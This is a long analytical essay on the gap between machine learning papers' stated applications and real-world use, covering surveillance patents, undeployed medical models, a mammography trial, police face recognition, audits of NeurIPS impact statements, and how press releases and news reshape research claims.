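The word list broadens the definition further because it includes "hand", "face", "man", "office", "street" and "recommend". A patent could qualify by describing the face of a cube or using the phrase "on the other hand". The team checked ten random patents for each word and dropped words that often meant something else, such as "store", which usually referred to computer memory. They report margins of error of only one or two percentage points, but they calculated these by resampling the papers, which doesn't account for patents that the search misclassified. I trust the close reading more than the fivefold rise.

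A patent also doesn't show that anyone has deployed the invention. It gives its owner a legal claim to something that may never be built, and it may cite a paper only as background. Kalluri and colleagues point to a principle from surveillance studies that the mere possibility of being watched can make people afraid and lead them to censor themselves. A camera on a street corner could plausibly have this effect, but a patent can't have it on people who don't know the patent exists.

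Direct evidence of how research is used is scarce. *The Weaponization of Computer Vision* (Garcia and Katirai, 2026) points out that outsiders can rarely trace a technology to a military or surveillance product unless somebody leaks the details. Researchers therefore have to use public substitutes, such as patents, contracts or conference sponsorship.

Garcia and Katirai looked at conference sponsorship and used a narrower definition of surveillance, one that involves actual or potential harm, coercion or control. They examined 469 companies and research institutes that sponsored the three main computer vision conferences between 2004 and 2024. They found documented military ties for 29% and surveillance ties for another 15%, or 44% in all. About a third of the sponsors with such ties didn't advertise them. But a large company counts even if defence is a small part of its business, and paying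 for a conference doesn't show that the company used any paper presented there. Garcia and Katirai say they can't establish causation.

One of Garcia and Katirai's cases shows how a sponsor's business can differ from a project's stated purpose. A 2020 workshop on fair face recognition had the stated aim of advancing the field "for the good of society". A linked contest to build accurate systems with less bias by gender and skin colour drew 151 participants. AnyVision, an Israeli face recognition company, paid for the prizes and helped label the images. Garcia and Katirai report that Israeli authorities are among its main clients and that its systems operate across the Occupied Palestinian Territory. They argue that such a company has its own reasons to want software that works equally well on darker faces. The case is evidence that AnyVision had a motive and an opportunity to use the contest's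 results, but they don't show that it put a winning method into a product.

They also describe research, partly funded by NATO, on finding landmines from the air. The same technique could help clear farmland after a war or open a path for an advancing army. The humanitarian use is real and urgent, and anyone who judged the work only by its sponsor might overlook it.

None of this shows how often later uses differ from the ones authors named. Kalluri and colleagues stress that they relied on what is stated in the papers and patents themselves, and conclude that the authors fully anticipated the surveillance. Some clearly did. One paper listed "people monitoring in public areas" among its applications. Patents were more explicit than papers, and one proposed automated patrols of the borders between the United States and its neighbours. But the team tallied papers and patents separately, and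 didn't count how many patents had a purpose that the cited paper left out. That count would be needed to measure how often uses differ.

### Medical models that never reached patients

In medicine, the more common problem is that the promised use doesn't happen. During the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic, researchers rushed to build models to detect the disease, or predict its course, from chest X-rays and CT scans. In *Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning to detect and prognosticate*, Roberts, Driggs and colleagues (2020) screened 2,212 studies for relevance and quality, then examined the remaining 61 in detail. They concluded that none of the models had potential clinical use.

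This was hard to see from the scores. The better X-ray designs had reported accuracies between 88% and 99%. But some studies compared adults who had COVID-19 with children who didn't, so a model could score well by telling adults from children. Of the 61 papers, 54 had a high risk of bias in at least one respect. Only 13 reported a test on data from a different source, and one of those had tested its model on images already used to train it.

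*AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* describes models trained on positive and negative images from separate collections, as researchers had often done. These models owed most of their performance to shortcuts that exploited differences between the collections. Some shortcuts also appeared in images from outside sources, so even a test on new data could miss the problem.

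Haste explains only part of this, because the gap persisted after the emergency. Berkhout, van Wijngaarden and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalization of Artificial Intelligence Applications in the Intensive Care Unit*, reviewed 1,263 studies that appeared between July 2020 and June 2024. They rated each study on a nine-step scale, adapted from NASA's, that runs from identifying a problem to routine use. No study reached the top step, and 74% had got no further than building a model. Another 24% had tested a model on patients from another setting. Twenty-five studies, or 2%, had put one into a working intensive care unit, and in five of those the staff didn't see its output.

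Research practice improved in some ways. The share of studies that tested a model in a new setting rose from 14% in 2020 to 34% in 2024. The share with a high risk of bias fell from 81% in an earlier review to 53%, but the share whose risk was unclear rose from 7% to 37%, so poor reporting may explain some of that drop.

The 2% figure isn't a success rate for models, because several studies may concern the same model, an early study may lead to a later trial, and a hospital can adopt a product without publishing anything. The search also ended in June 2024, so it can't show how hospitals use the much stronger language models of 2026.

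More recent reviews have similar findings. *From chronic kidney disease classification to genuine early prediction*, published in October 2026, covers 169 studies of AI for kidney disease. It found no evidence of deployment in 159 of them, and none followed patients forward to see whether a model improved their care. Nine presented a prototype or an application, which the review rightly does not count as clinical use.

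Some models do reach patients. In *Characterizing patients who benefit from mature medical AI models*, Chen, Li and Lin (2026) used a classifier to find 6,188 studies of AI for clinical decisions across medicine, in a search that ended in January 2024. Of these, 510 (8%) concerned models that had regulatory approval or were in active clinical use. In the 171 studies with enough detail to analyse, the models had an average accuracy of 81.7%, compared with 77.8% for clinicians.

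The models' advantage over clinicians depended on location. In the country or city where they were developed, models scored 82.9% against clinicians' 77.3%. Elsewhere they scored 74.1% against 76.3%, a difference that was not statistically significant. A claim that a model outperforms doctors may therefore be true where the model was developed but unsupported in other places. None of the 171 studies included patients from a low-income country.

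Deng, Zhou and colleagues (2026) argue in *Translating machine learning innovations into clinical practice* that many projects stop after a test on old records and never include a plan to reach patients. They therefore think "translational lag", which medical researchers often call the gap between papers and practice, is too generous a term because it implies that the benefits are merely late. Their piece is an editorial, but the intensive care figures fit it. Of the studies that developed a model, 46% used one family of public datasets, which researchers can analyse without working with a hospital. Such a paper may still be good research, but its introduction shouldn't suggest that a hospital is about to use the result.

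### What adequate support looks like

The claim that AI can support breast screening has proper evidence behind it. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of two kinds of screening. In one group, two radiologists read each mammogram, as is usual. In the other, software determined whether one or two radiologists should read it and helped them detect suspicious areas.

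The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening misses and doctors diagnose before the next round or within two years of the last one. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The researchers had decided in advance that AI would pass if its rate was at most 20% higher. Allowing for chance, the true rate with AI could be anywhere from 35% lower to 18% higher, so AI passed, but the trial did not establish that it reduces interval cancers.

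The evidence of a benefit was clearer for detection. Screening with AI caught 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it. Both methods correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women. AI also reduced the radiologists' reading workload. A health minister who read that AI can improve breast screening would have good reason to believe it, at least for this software in a programme like Sweden's.

The trial provided support because it tested the use itself. Radiologists used the software on ordinary screening patients, and the researchers compared the results with existing practice. The trial did not show whether fewer women die, which would take longer to find out. Its results also don't support claims about other mammogram classifiers, even those that score higher on a benchmark.

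### Face recognition and the police

Face recognition was put to the use that papers named, but the benchmark results poorly predicted how well it would work. In 2014, Taigman and colleagues described their system as "closely approaching human-level performance". Kou and colleagues set this claim, among others, beside the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams to illustrate the claim-reality gap.

As in the invented search for a missing teenager, a benchmark result covers only one part of the task. An officer first has to choose an image. The software may then suggest candidates even if the culprit isn't in the database. Afterwards, someone has to decide how much weight a match deserves and whether there is any other evidence. A mistake at any of these points can put an innocent person in a cell. The Williams case shows why a score like the one from 2014 can't support a claim that the technology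 is reliable in police work, though it doesn't prove that the score was wrong.

Others have been wrongly arrested as Williams was. In 2023, Kalluri and colleagues counted at least four wrongful arrests in the United States linked to face recognition, all of Black men. Nobody can calculate an error rate from this count without knowing how many searches police had run. In *Surveillance Technologies and Constitutional Law*, Slobogin and Brayne (2023) describe face recognition as one of several tools that urban police departments typically use every day, and find that the effectiveness and reliability of these tools are largely unstudied. The Swedish mammography software, by contrast, was tested in a trial with more than 100,000 women.

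Better benchmark scores may still have helped to create the market. Garcia and Katirai found almost no surveillance companies among conference sponsors in the early years, then a rise from about 2014, which they connect to advances in face recognition accuracy, citing the Taigman paper among others. This is only a match in timing, but the scores could plausibly have attracted buyers, even though they are a poor guide to how well a system would work for those buyers' own uses.

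### What a named application predicts

When a paper names an application, readers can predict fairly well what kind of data the method will be used on. Inventions that build on a paper about tracking shoppers will probably track people too, though perhaps at a border instead of in a shop. Readers can infer less from a paper that names no application. Kalluri and colleagues found that surveillance patents also drew on work in general areas such as computer graphics, where authors may not have had people in mind.

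The use a paper names is a poor guide to whether anyone will use the method. In Berkhout and colleagues' intensive care review, predicting death was the most common aim among studies that didn't reach a working unit, shared by 33% of them. None of the 25 studies that did reach one had that aim. Thirteen of the 25 analysed images or video, an aim of only 4% of the others. Berkhout and colleagues don't establish why, but a prediction of death may be hard to act on, while clinicians already have images to interpret.

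Policymakers would learn more from where a model has been tried, and on whom, than from the use its authors name. Even good results may hold only where the model was tried, as the results from Chen and colleagues suggest. None of these researchers tracked a set of application claims from paper introductions to see whether each came true, so nobody can yet say how likely a typical claim is to come true.

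## What have authors written in their impact statements?

Most authors have written a short paragraph with more about benefits than harms. NeurIPS required impact statements in 2020, which gave researchers nearly 1,900 to compare, and later studies examined other years and fields. The evidence about what authors write is therefore good, but none of these studies tested how reporters or officials would interpret the statements.

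### The 2020 statements in numbers

For *AI Ethics Statements* (2021), Ashurst, Hine and colleagues collected the statements from all 1,898 papers in the 2020 NeurIPS proceedings. The statements averaged 169 words, or about seven sentences. The median was 138 words, well below the 191 words of an example that the conference had given authors.

The shortest statements read "Not applicable", an answer the organisers had allowed for very theoretical work. To count such opt-outs, Ashurst and colleagues treated anything over 60 words as a genuine attempt and read the 361 shorter statements themselves. They judged 185 to be opt-outs, or 10% of all statements. That count includes 45 of the 74 statements that were ambiguous, such as one that mentioned that the method "brings risk" but didn't elaborate. However those 74 are classified, the figure stays between 7% and 11%, so the ambiguity hardly matters.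 The 60-word cut-off could matter more, because any opt-out longer than that was counted as a genuine attempt.

How often authors opted out depended heavily on the subject. The share was 25% in theory and 24% in optimisation, the mathematics of finding a model's best settings, but 2% in applications and 1% in work on the social aspects of machine learning. Statements were also shorter where more authors opted out, averaging 117 words in theory and 211 in social aspects.

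Impact statements in the 35 papers on natural language processing, which deals with text and speech, averaged 340 words, about twice the 166-word average for the 96 computer vision papers. Most of that gap comes from one paper, so it is weak evidence that language researchers take social effects far more seriously. The paper in which OpenAI introduced GPT-3, a language model that preceded ChatGPT, had a 4,337-word statement, more than a third of the total for all 35 papers. Without that paper, the average falls to 223 words, about a third more than in computer vision.

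The GPT-3 statement was also unusually detailed on misuse, fairness and energy use, and some of the paper's authors had worked mainly on that analysis. Few research teams can assign people to write about impact.

### What word counts miss

Ashurst and colleagues also used lists of synonyms to estimate how positive the statements were. On average, a statement contained 4.6 words related to "positive" and 3.6 related to "negative". Words related to "strength" appeared 1.3 times on average and words related to "limitation" 0.6 times. Only 37% of statements contained any word related to "limitation".

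They rightly call these counts a crude proxy. An author who writes that a method could be used in healthcare probably means this as a benefit, but the sentence contains no synonym for "positive". "Positive" and "negative" also have technical meanings in machine learning, where a "false positive" is a mistake. And counting doesn't distinguish serious harms from trivial ones, since a warning about electricity bills and a warning about mass surveillance may each contain one negative word. The counts suggest that authors leaned towards the positive, but the gap between 4.6 and 3.6 is weak evidence of how strongly.

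Counts of topic words can also be hard to interpret. "Bias" and "biases" together appeared 641 times, "privacy" 403 times and "safety" 202 times. "Adversarial" appeared 296 times, but some authors who used it may have been discussing generative adversarial networks, a popular technique for generating images, rather than attacks.

"Medical" appeared 238 times and "surveillance" 79 times, although the conference had 96 papers in computer vision and only 12 in health. Authors evidently often chose medicine when they needed an example application. The studies of patents and hospital models suggest that surveillance would often have been a more realistic example for computer vision.

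Impact statements varied partly because authors understood the task differently. Some wrote only about benefits to society, and others only about effects on their technical field. Some asked whether their paper introduced any new harm, and some discussed reproducibility, which is a different matter. A few worked through the four bullet points in the template. Ashurst and colleagues blame thin official guidance for much of this. They also suggest that some authors confused the requirement with the impact sections of grant applications, which usually promote a project's benefits.

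The statements also reflect the expectations of a narrow group. Two-thirds of the papers had an author at a North American institution and 13% had one at Google, while only three papers had an author at an African institution. Statements averaged 182 words in papers written entirely in the United States and 135 words in papers written entirely in China. Ashurst and colleagues say this difference may reflect different attitudes to ethics or, more simply, the extra effort some authors need to write in English.

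### How authors describe consequences

For *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements*, Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos (2021) read 300 of the 2020 statements and sorted their contents into themes. Bias came up in 24% of the statements, robustness or reliability in 21% and privacy in 19%. The environment and interpretability (how well people can understand what a model does) each came up in 10%. Only 6% dealt with effects on jobs and labour.

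Nanayakkara and colleagues also studied how authors expressed these consequences. An example of what they looked for is the invented face-matching paper's forecast that wider use may shorten searches but may also make covert surveillance cheaper.

Valence is whether a consequence is good or bad, and this forecast contains one good consequence and one bad one. Many real statements were less balanced. Some authors left out harms or said there were none, and others mentioned them only briefly.

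Specificity is how precisely authors describe a consequence. "Covert surveillance" is more specific than "misuse", but it leaves open whether the police, an employer or a former partner would be watching. A legislator would need to know, because different laws apply to each. Authors who write that an outcome "may" happen express uncertainty without indicating whether they think it is likely or barely possible.

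The forecast also doesn't specify a time frame. Ashurst and colleagues found a real statement that considered only immediate impacts, such as those within the next six months. Almost any research paper would look harmless by that standard, since a new method can take years to reach a product.

The forecast also doesn't identify who would be affected, beyond the people being searched for or watched. Real authors sometimes had other researchers in mind, although NeurIPS had asked about effects on society. Nanayakkara and colleagues found statements that dealt with technical effects, such as making other researchers' work more efficient. The word counts from Ashurst and colleagues fit this finding. "Researchers" appeared 271 times across all the statements, more often than "users" (224) or "people" (206).

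Finally, Nanayakkara and colleagues looked at what authors recommended and who they thought should act. The invented forecast contains no recommendations. It could have included a call for legislators to restrict live searches, or for developers not to sell the method to police forces without an audit. Either would give an outside reader something to agree or disagree with.

### Who is supposed to prevent the harm

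In *Examining Responsibility and Deliberation in AI Impact Statements and Ethics Reviews*, Liu, Nanayakkara and colleagues (2022) considered who should act. They examined NeurIPS papers from 2021, when a separate impact statement was no longer compulsory. (David Liu, the first author, is not the Liu of the summarisation study.)

Most authors stopped writing impact statements. A search for phrases such as "societal impact" found a discussion of impact in 768 papers, or 33%. The median discussion in the main text was 113 words long, shorter than the year before. Some discussions were only in an appendix.

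The search may have missed discussions that used other words. To check, Liu and colleagues read a dozen of the 1,566 papers it had passed over and found no discussion of impact in any of them. Because the sample was so small, as many as one in five of the passed-over papers could still contain one. The closest thing to an impact discussion in the papers they read was an introduction that claimed real-world applications as motivation but didn't discuss how those applications might affect people.

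Liu and colleagues then read a random sample of 231 statements closely. They looked at agency (whether authors seemed to think they could identify or reduce a harm) and at whether authors took responsibility for doing so.

Authors often attributed the harm to somebody else. In 33 statements (14%), it came from malicious users, typically people who make deepfakes or fake news, or who spy on others. In 23 (10%), it came from biased data or a flawed existing model, and in 41 (18%), from using the method in the wrong setting or for the wrong task. One team wrote that its approach to video could serve "a variety of purposes beyond our control".

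Such authors are often right. Someone who publishes a better image generator can't stop a stranger from making fake photographs with it. But authors can usually do something to reduce harm, and NeurIPS suggests several measures, including restricting access to a model and publishing a defence along with an attack. Authors proposed a way to reduce a harm in only 26 of the 231 statements (11%), and had already put one into practice in only five (2%). In one of those five, the authors worried about the energy needed to train large models and pointed to their own algorithm, which needs less computing. This does reduce the harm, though researchers also like to publish more efficient algorithms for their own sake.

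Other authors told practitioners to use "caution" or "care" but gave little guidance on what that would involve. Some left the question of impacts to future work. Others argued that their paper merely shared the problems of its subfield. One team working on clustering, which groups similar data together, acknowledged that clustering has problems with fairness and privacy but didn't expect its own research to add new ones.

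The clustering team was probably correct, since one more clustering method is unlikely to change much. But every other team in the subfield can say the same, and if they all do, each paper's statement may be accurate while nobody deals with the harm the papers have in common.

Ethics reviewers disagreed about the argument that a paper's ethical problem is common to its field. In 14 of the 96 reviews that Liu and colleagues read, the reviewer described an ethical problem as part of a larger one in the field. One reviewer wrote that the possible misuse of an image-generating technique wasn't unique to it and shouldn't prevent acceptance. Another wanted authors to address the amount of data their approach needed, even though they said every other approach needed just as much.

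Liu and colleagues are too hard on authors in one respect. They treat the 84 statements (36%) that mention positive impacts as minimising the negative ones, because NeurIPS had asked for a focus on harm that year. But nearly all of these statements also discussed harms, and the conference had explicitly asked for both a year earlier. Only two statements claimed that the good would outweigh the bad. Few statements proposed ways to reduce harm, which is much stronger evidence that authors were avoiding the problem.

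### Research on fooling machine learning systems

Adversarial machine learning is the study of how people can attack models and how to prevent those attacks. An attacker might alter a photograph slightly so that a classifier mislabels it, or add bad examples to the training data. Because researchers in this field study misuse, one might expect them to write good impact statements.

In *Adversarial for Good?*, Albert, Delano and colleagues (2021) audited 91 adversarial machine learning papers from NeurIPS 2020. Of the 88 with an impact statement, 58 mainly restated the paper's conclusions or plans for future work. Nearly half of the 88 statements (43) named no negative impact. Among the rest, the most common concern was security, which appeared in 23 statements, usually because an attacker might use the published attack. Thirteen statements covered other harms to society and five covered environmental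 harm. Only 28 cited any other work, although under the 2018 proposal behind the requirement, authors would have supported each impact with citations.

In their audit, Albert and colleagues mainly argue against an assumption they found in 62 of the 88 statements, that making models harder to fool is good whatever the model is for. If a government uses face recognition to identify protesters, a protester who can fool the system may be better off, and research that makes the system more robust helps the government. They think attacks could help people resist harmful systems, and that the field's assumptions keep researchers from building attacks for this purpose.

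The example is a persuasive argument that robustness isn't always good, but it doesn't show that robustness is usually bad. The researchers who wrote the audited papers mostly had self-driving cars and healthcare in mind, where nearly everyone would want a model that is hard to fool. A few of them acknowledged that robustness can also serve harmful uses, and one team wrote that no technique for improving robustness can be limited to applications with a positive impact.

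Albert and colleagues had a cause to promote, which could have affected how they judged an assumption that authors seldom state. At least two people labelled each paper and settled disagreements by discussion. The finding that 43 statements named no harm is less open to interpretation than the finding about values.

### Music

Newer audits show the same habits have persisted in other fields. *Ethics Statements in AI Music Papers* (Barnett, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) compared two conferences with different policies on ethics statements. The International Society for Music Information Retrieval (ISMIR) gives authors an optional extra page, so adding a statement doesn't require cutting anything else. Even so, only 37 of the 133 papers from 2024 (28%) included one. In six of the 37, the authors wrote only that an ethics board had approved the project. In another two, they either saw no potential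 for ethical issues or described their data without discussing its effects. That left 29 papers, or 22% of the total, with a discussion of possible harm.

New Interfaces for Musical Expression (NIME) requires an impact statement. Of its 50 papers from 2024 and 2025 that mentioned AI, machine learning or neural networks, 49 had one. Most were a single paragraph that followed the wording of the instructions, which cover funding, conflicts of interest and the consent of participants. The instructions apparently largely determined what authors wrote. NIME did not specifically ask how a new instrument might affect working musicians, and few authors discussed this in their statements. Some did discuss ethics elsewhere in the paper.

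Barnett and colleagues also examined 25 prominent papers on generating music, of which 20 had at least one author from industry. Only 13 included some form of ethics statement. Two of those discussed copyright infringement, compared with 13 of the 29 useful statements at ISMIR. Barnett and colleagues suspect that companies are wary of mentioning it. That is plausible, since an admission that a model may copy songs could be cited in a lawsuit. But the numbers are small, and the audit includes no evidence from the companies about how they decided what to write.

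Some authors wrote more openly about the law, but did so to defend themselves. One team disclosed that it had scraped about 50,000 songs from Spotify, then used its ethics statement to argue that this was legal. A reader would learn the team's legal position, but not how it thought the model might affect the songwriters.

The 13 statements averaged 281 words, but as with GPT-3, one long statement raised the average. It had 1,576 words, and the other 12 averaged about 173.

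### AI agents for cyberattack

The gap between naming a harm and doing something about it is especially clear in research on AI agents that attack computer systems. Researchers build these agents to test defences, but criminals could also use them. *Recognition Without Mitigation* (Happe and Cito, 2026) examined 54 papers from 2023 to 2026 that present such agents.

All 54 papers identified somebody who would benefit, and 72% cited a shortage of security testers or the goal of making security available to more people. While 57% mentioned possible misuse, only 15% reported a concrete measure to reduce it, such as limiting access to the agent or advising defenders on how to deal with this kind of attacker. Precautions to keep the experiment from causing damage were described in 91% of the papers. Those precautions are sensible, but they don't protect anyone from a person who later obtains the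 agent.

The 15% figure depends on a strict definition that excludes generic security advice and code withheld without explanation. Happe and Cito also made the most charitable calculation they could, counting any such advice or withheld code as a safeguard and any laboratory precaution as awareness of the danger. On that basis, 96% of the papers showed awareness and 70% had a safeguard, a much narrower gap.

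These papers are a harder test of impact statements than most of the NeurIPS ones, because someone who has built a working attack agent, unlike a clustering researcher, can't reasonably say that harm is remote.

### The ICML disclaimer

Nobody appears to have published a count of how many ICML authors use the standard disclaimer that no consequence needs to be highlighted. This is surprising, because the papers are public and the wording is easy to search for.

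The closest figure for how often authors copy impact statements comes from disclosures of AI use. *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* (2026) analysed 12,577 such disclosures from ICLR submissions. An identical disclosure appeared in 95 submissions, under 1% of the total, which suggests that some authors will copy a statement that is supposed to describe their own work. This figure can't be used to estimate how often authors use the ICML disclaimer, because the organisers invite authors to copy that disclaimer.

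Searching for the sentences would not be enough to produce a useful count. The count would have to exclude papers like the preprint by Xia and colleagues, which contains the disclaimer only because they left ICML's instructions in place of a statement, and separate authors who used the disclaimer alone from those who added their own discussion.

The most informative step would be to compare each disclaimer with the paper's introduction. A disclaimer is unremarkable if the introduction is about proving a theorem, but if the authors promise better cancer diagnosis there, it would mean that they thought the benefit worth highlighting but not the effects of a missed tumour.

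### Checklist answers in 2026

The current equivalent of an impact statement at NeurIPS is the checklist question on whether a paper discusses both positive and negative impacts. Six papers from 2026 show the variety of answers but not how common each kind is.

Some authors use the form to point to a proper discussion. *ARA* (2026), which presents a system for assessing whether published research can be reproduced, answered yes and described specific effects, including relief for overworked peer reviewers and a possible change in what reviewers and authors owe each other. *Learning Biological Hierarchies in Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2026) also answered yes and referred readers to its introduction, its discussion and a detailed statement in an appendix.

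*Jet-Long* (2026), a paper on helping language models handle longer texts, separates its measured results from possible benefits, such as lower energy use. This distinction is what readers outside the field most need, but it appears in Appendix K, where few of them will come across it.

Other authors still use the subfield argument from 2021. *A Model of Diverse Sampling from Language Models* (2026) answers "N/A" because the work has "no direct path to a specific application or deployment", and says any impacts would come from whatever system used the method. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (2026) makes a similar case but answers yes. It calls its own impacts negligible, while acknowledging that its field "has clear potential negative impacts", which it discusses in the appendices.

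Rudoler, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning*, developed a way to measure hidden tendencies in how neural networks learn. They too answered "N/A", but explained that the paper discusses practical benefits, such as helping engineers understand their training choices with fewer resources, but not harms. They added that the method could speed up neural network development and so shares the general risks of advancing AI, none of which are specific to this work.

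That explanation is candid, but it doesn't match the box they ticked. NeurIPS defines "N/A" to mean the work has no societal impact, and Rudoler and colleagues had just described some. "No" would have been more accurate, since the question asks whether the paper discusses both positive and negative impacts. A tally of the boxes would separate them from the looped-reasoning authors, even though in their written justifications both teams acknowledged risks in the wider field and saw little that was particular to their own work.

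### Are short statements evasive?

Theorists opted out about 12 times as often as applied researchers. This suggests that short statements tend to be accurate reports that the work has no foreseeable use, rather than evasions. If authors opted out mainly to hide harms, they should have done so most in applied research, where there is more to hide.

This isn't conclusive, because applied researchers may have known that reviewers would object to "Not applicable" and evaded the question less obviously by writing a paragraph about benefits. Theory and optimisation also account for only about 79 of the 185 opt-outs, or 43%. The rest came from areas such as algorithms and deep learning, which include both abstract and practical work, so one would have to read the papers to judge them.

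Theorists disagreed about whether their work had consequences. Liu and colleagues read 231 statements from 2021, and in 18 of them (8%) authors wrote that theoretical work has no societal impact. Yet three-quarters of the theory authors at the 2020 conference wrote a statement even though they were allowed to skip it.

Longer impact statements are not necessarily more honest. If a theorist proves that an algorithm converges slightly faster and then writes that this may lead to safer self-driving cars, the paper doesn't support that application claim. "Not applicable" would have been more accurate and less likely to mislead a reporter. Requiring researchers to discuss impact can lead them to exaggerate benefits as well as admit harms.

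Consistency with the paper's introduction is a better test of an impact statement than length. Hecht and colleagues argued in their 2018 proposal that authors who predict benefits can't claim ignorance of harms. By that standard, a two-word statement is fine if the introduction promised nothing, but an author who promises to help hospitals and then calls the work too abstract to affect society has contradicted themselves. None of these audits compared statements with introductions across a large sample. Albert and colleagues found that 36 of their 88 statements mentioned a specific use and 43 named no harm, but they counted these separately, so the figures don't show how many statements did both.

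Their audit does suggest a third explanation. Authors who study attacks almost certainly thought about misuse, but many of those who named no harm probably saw none. They believed that making a system more secure is good for everyone, and may not have considered that a more secure system could hurt the people it is used on.

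## What happens to application claims on the way to a news story?

Researchers have studied this question most closely in health research. When a health news story makes a stronger claim than the paper does, the stronger claim usually comes from a university press office, and journalists repeat it. Machine learning may work differently, because companies announce much of the news themselves and reporters can read the preprint. Most of the evidence covers only one step between paper and news story, and only some of it concerns machine learning.

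Claims can also be overstated in the paper itself. *RIGOURATE* (2026) is a system for scoring how far claims in ICLR and NeurIPS papers go beyond the evidence in the same paper. An abstract can even exaggerate the results in its own paper. According to the abstract of *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024), media attention to AI rose tenfold in the six months after ChatGPT's launch. In the body, the average number of articles rises from 132 a month to 842, a little over sixfold. A reporter who quoted the abstract accurately would still overstate the increase.

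### Press releases

*The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2014) compared 462 press releases from 20 leading British universities with the journal articles they announced and with 668 news stories. A release or story counted as exaggerated if it went further than the journal article. For example, if an article reported that people who drink wine have higher rates of cancer, a release saying that wine increases the risk would be exaggerated.

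The releases dated from 2011. In *The association between exaggeration in health-related science news and academic press releases*, Bratton, Adams and colleagues (2019) repeated the study with 348 releases from 2014 and 2015. Each cell in the table gives the original study's figure first, then the replication's.

| Kind of exaggeration | Press releases that had it | News stories that had it when the release did | News stories that had it when the release didn't |
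|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | 40%, 51% | 58%, 49% | 17%, 60% |
| Causal claims from correlations | 33%, 27% | 81%, 82% | 18%, 16% |
| Claims about people from animal or cell studies | 36%, 21% | 86%, 72% | 10%, 9% |

For causal claims and animal research, exaggeration in the news was closely associated with exaggeration in press releases in both periods. The association disappeared for advice, perhaps because exaggerated advice is hard to define. If a study links chocolate to a lower risk of disease and a press officer adds a reminder not to overindulge, the reminder counts as exaggeration under this method.

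Neither study can show that the releases caused the exaggerated news, because a scientist who overstates a finding to the press office may also overstate it to reporters. Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2016) point out in *Exaggerations and Caveats in Press Releases and Health-Related Science News* that scientists approve university press releases, so press officers don't act alone.

Exaggerated releases didn't clearly get more coverage. In 2011, 57% of the releases with exaggerated causal claims led to at least one news story, compared with 50% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But Bratton and colleagues cite a Dutch study in which exaggerated releases were 1.5 times as likely to get coverage, so press officers who think exaggeration increases coverage may sometimes be right.

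Press offices can also improve. Exaggerated claims from animal research became rarer between the two samples, possibly because most of the universities had promised to be open about animal research in their press releases. *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news* (Bratton, Adams and colleagues, 2020) also reports a fall in exaggerated causal claims.

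All of this research is about health. The leap from mice to patients is the closest match to a machine learning application claim, because both go from what the researchers tested to what the public cares about. But the method would miss many application claims, because it uses the journal article as the baseline. The invented face-matching paper already contains the claim that its method is "useful for finding missing persons", so a press release that repeated the phrase would count as accurate, and so would a news story that copied the release.

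### Company announcements

Much AI news starts with a company. Nielsen, in *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*, describes a 2018 study of British coverage that found nearly 60% of articles were tied to industry products, initiatives or announcements. Industry supplied 33% of the sources, almost twice as many as universities. A Canadian team found that reporters in Canada covered AI more as business news than as science.

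A news story can repeat a company's own wording. In *A checklist of eighteen pitfalls in AI journalism* (2022), Kapoor and Narayanan examine a 2019 *New York Times* article about Bakpax, a product for marking schoolwork. The article repeatedly said that Bakpax could "read students' handwriting" and "auto-grade" homework, terms that Kapoor and Narayanan also found on an archived copy of the company's website. The article also said that the system "teaches itself how to score", but it compared students' answers with correct ones that someone had entered.

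The article presented research as support for the product. The reporter wrote that studies showed machine learning systems could outperform human tutors, but the study cited for this never mentions machine learning. So an application claim can appear in the news with a citation even though no researcher made it.

Kapoor and Narayanan drew their examples of flawed coverage from more than 50 stories in five publications, but they don't count how often each problem occurred.

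### Do reporters make findings sound more certain?

Journalists seem, on average, to make application claims sound less certain. Pei and Jurgens (2021), in *Measuring Sentence-Level and Aspect-Level (Un)certainty in Science Communications*, matched 6,586 findings in scientific abstracts from many fields with descriptions of the same findings in American news. They trained a language model on findings that people had rated for certainty, then used it to rate both versions. The news versions were rated less certain, even after the researchers adjusted for factors such as field, journal and sentence length.

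Some of this may be simplification rather than caution. The model treats vagueness as uncertainty, and news stories were vaguer about numbers, perhaps because reporters write "roughly" instead of giving an exact figure. Reporters were also more likely than scientists to leave out the scientists' own expressions of doubt. They did seem careful about recommendations, though. When an abstract was confident about what people should do, the news version tended to be less certain.

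The study is less informative about application claims. Pei and Jurgens took only results and conclusions from the abstracts, so they left out most motivational framing. They also matched two sentences only if the sentences shared at least three words, ignoring word endings and very common words. This method is most likely to miss the claims that reporters change most. For example, the invented headline "New AI finds missing people" shares only two words with "useful for finding missing persons", so they would have excluded this pair.

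Derouin's (2022) article about the study, *Study shows journalists tend to temper—not exaggerate—scientific claims*, which the University of Michigan supplied, mentions the nearly 129,000 news stories that Pei and Jurgens collected but not the much smaller number of findings they compared.

### How CNN displaced a study's main finding

A news story can keep a paper's caution and still mislead. In September 2019, CNN reported on a scientific review under the headline "AI may be as effective as medical specialists at diagnosing disease". According to *Eighteen pitfalls to beware of in AI journalism*, a post by Kapoor and Narayanan on AI as Normal Technology, the review found that fewer than 1% of papers on AI diagnostic tools followed robust reporting practices.

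CNN did include this criticism at the end of the story, where an expert said the real news was that "the general standard of evaluating performance of AI is shoddy", not that AI might be as good as health professionals. By then, readers had seen the headline, a picture of a robot arm shaking a human hand and an opening sentence that largely repeated the headline. Those who stopped early would have learned that AI diagnosis was promising, when the review's main lesson was that the evidence for it was poor.

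Pei and Jurgens' method would probably rate the headline as cautious because it contains "may". The main problem was CNN's choice of which finding to lead with, which more hedging would not have fixed. A headline saying that few studies of AI diagnosis meet good standards would have been just as short.

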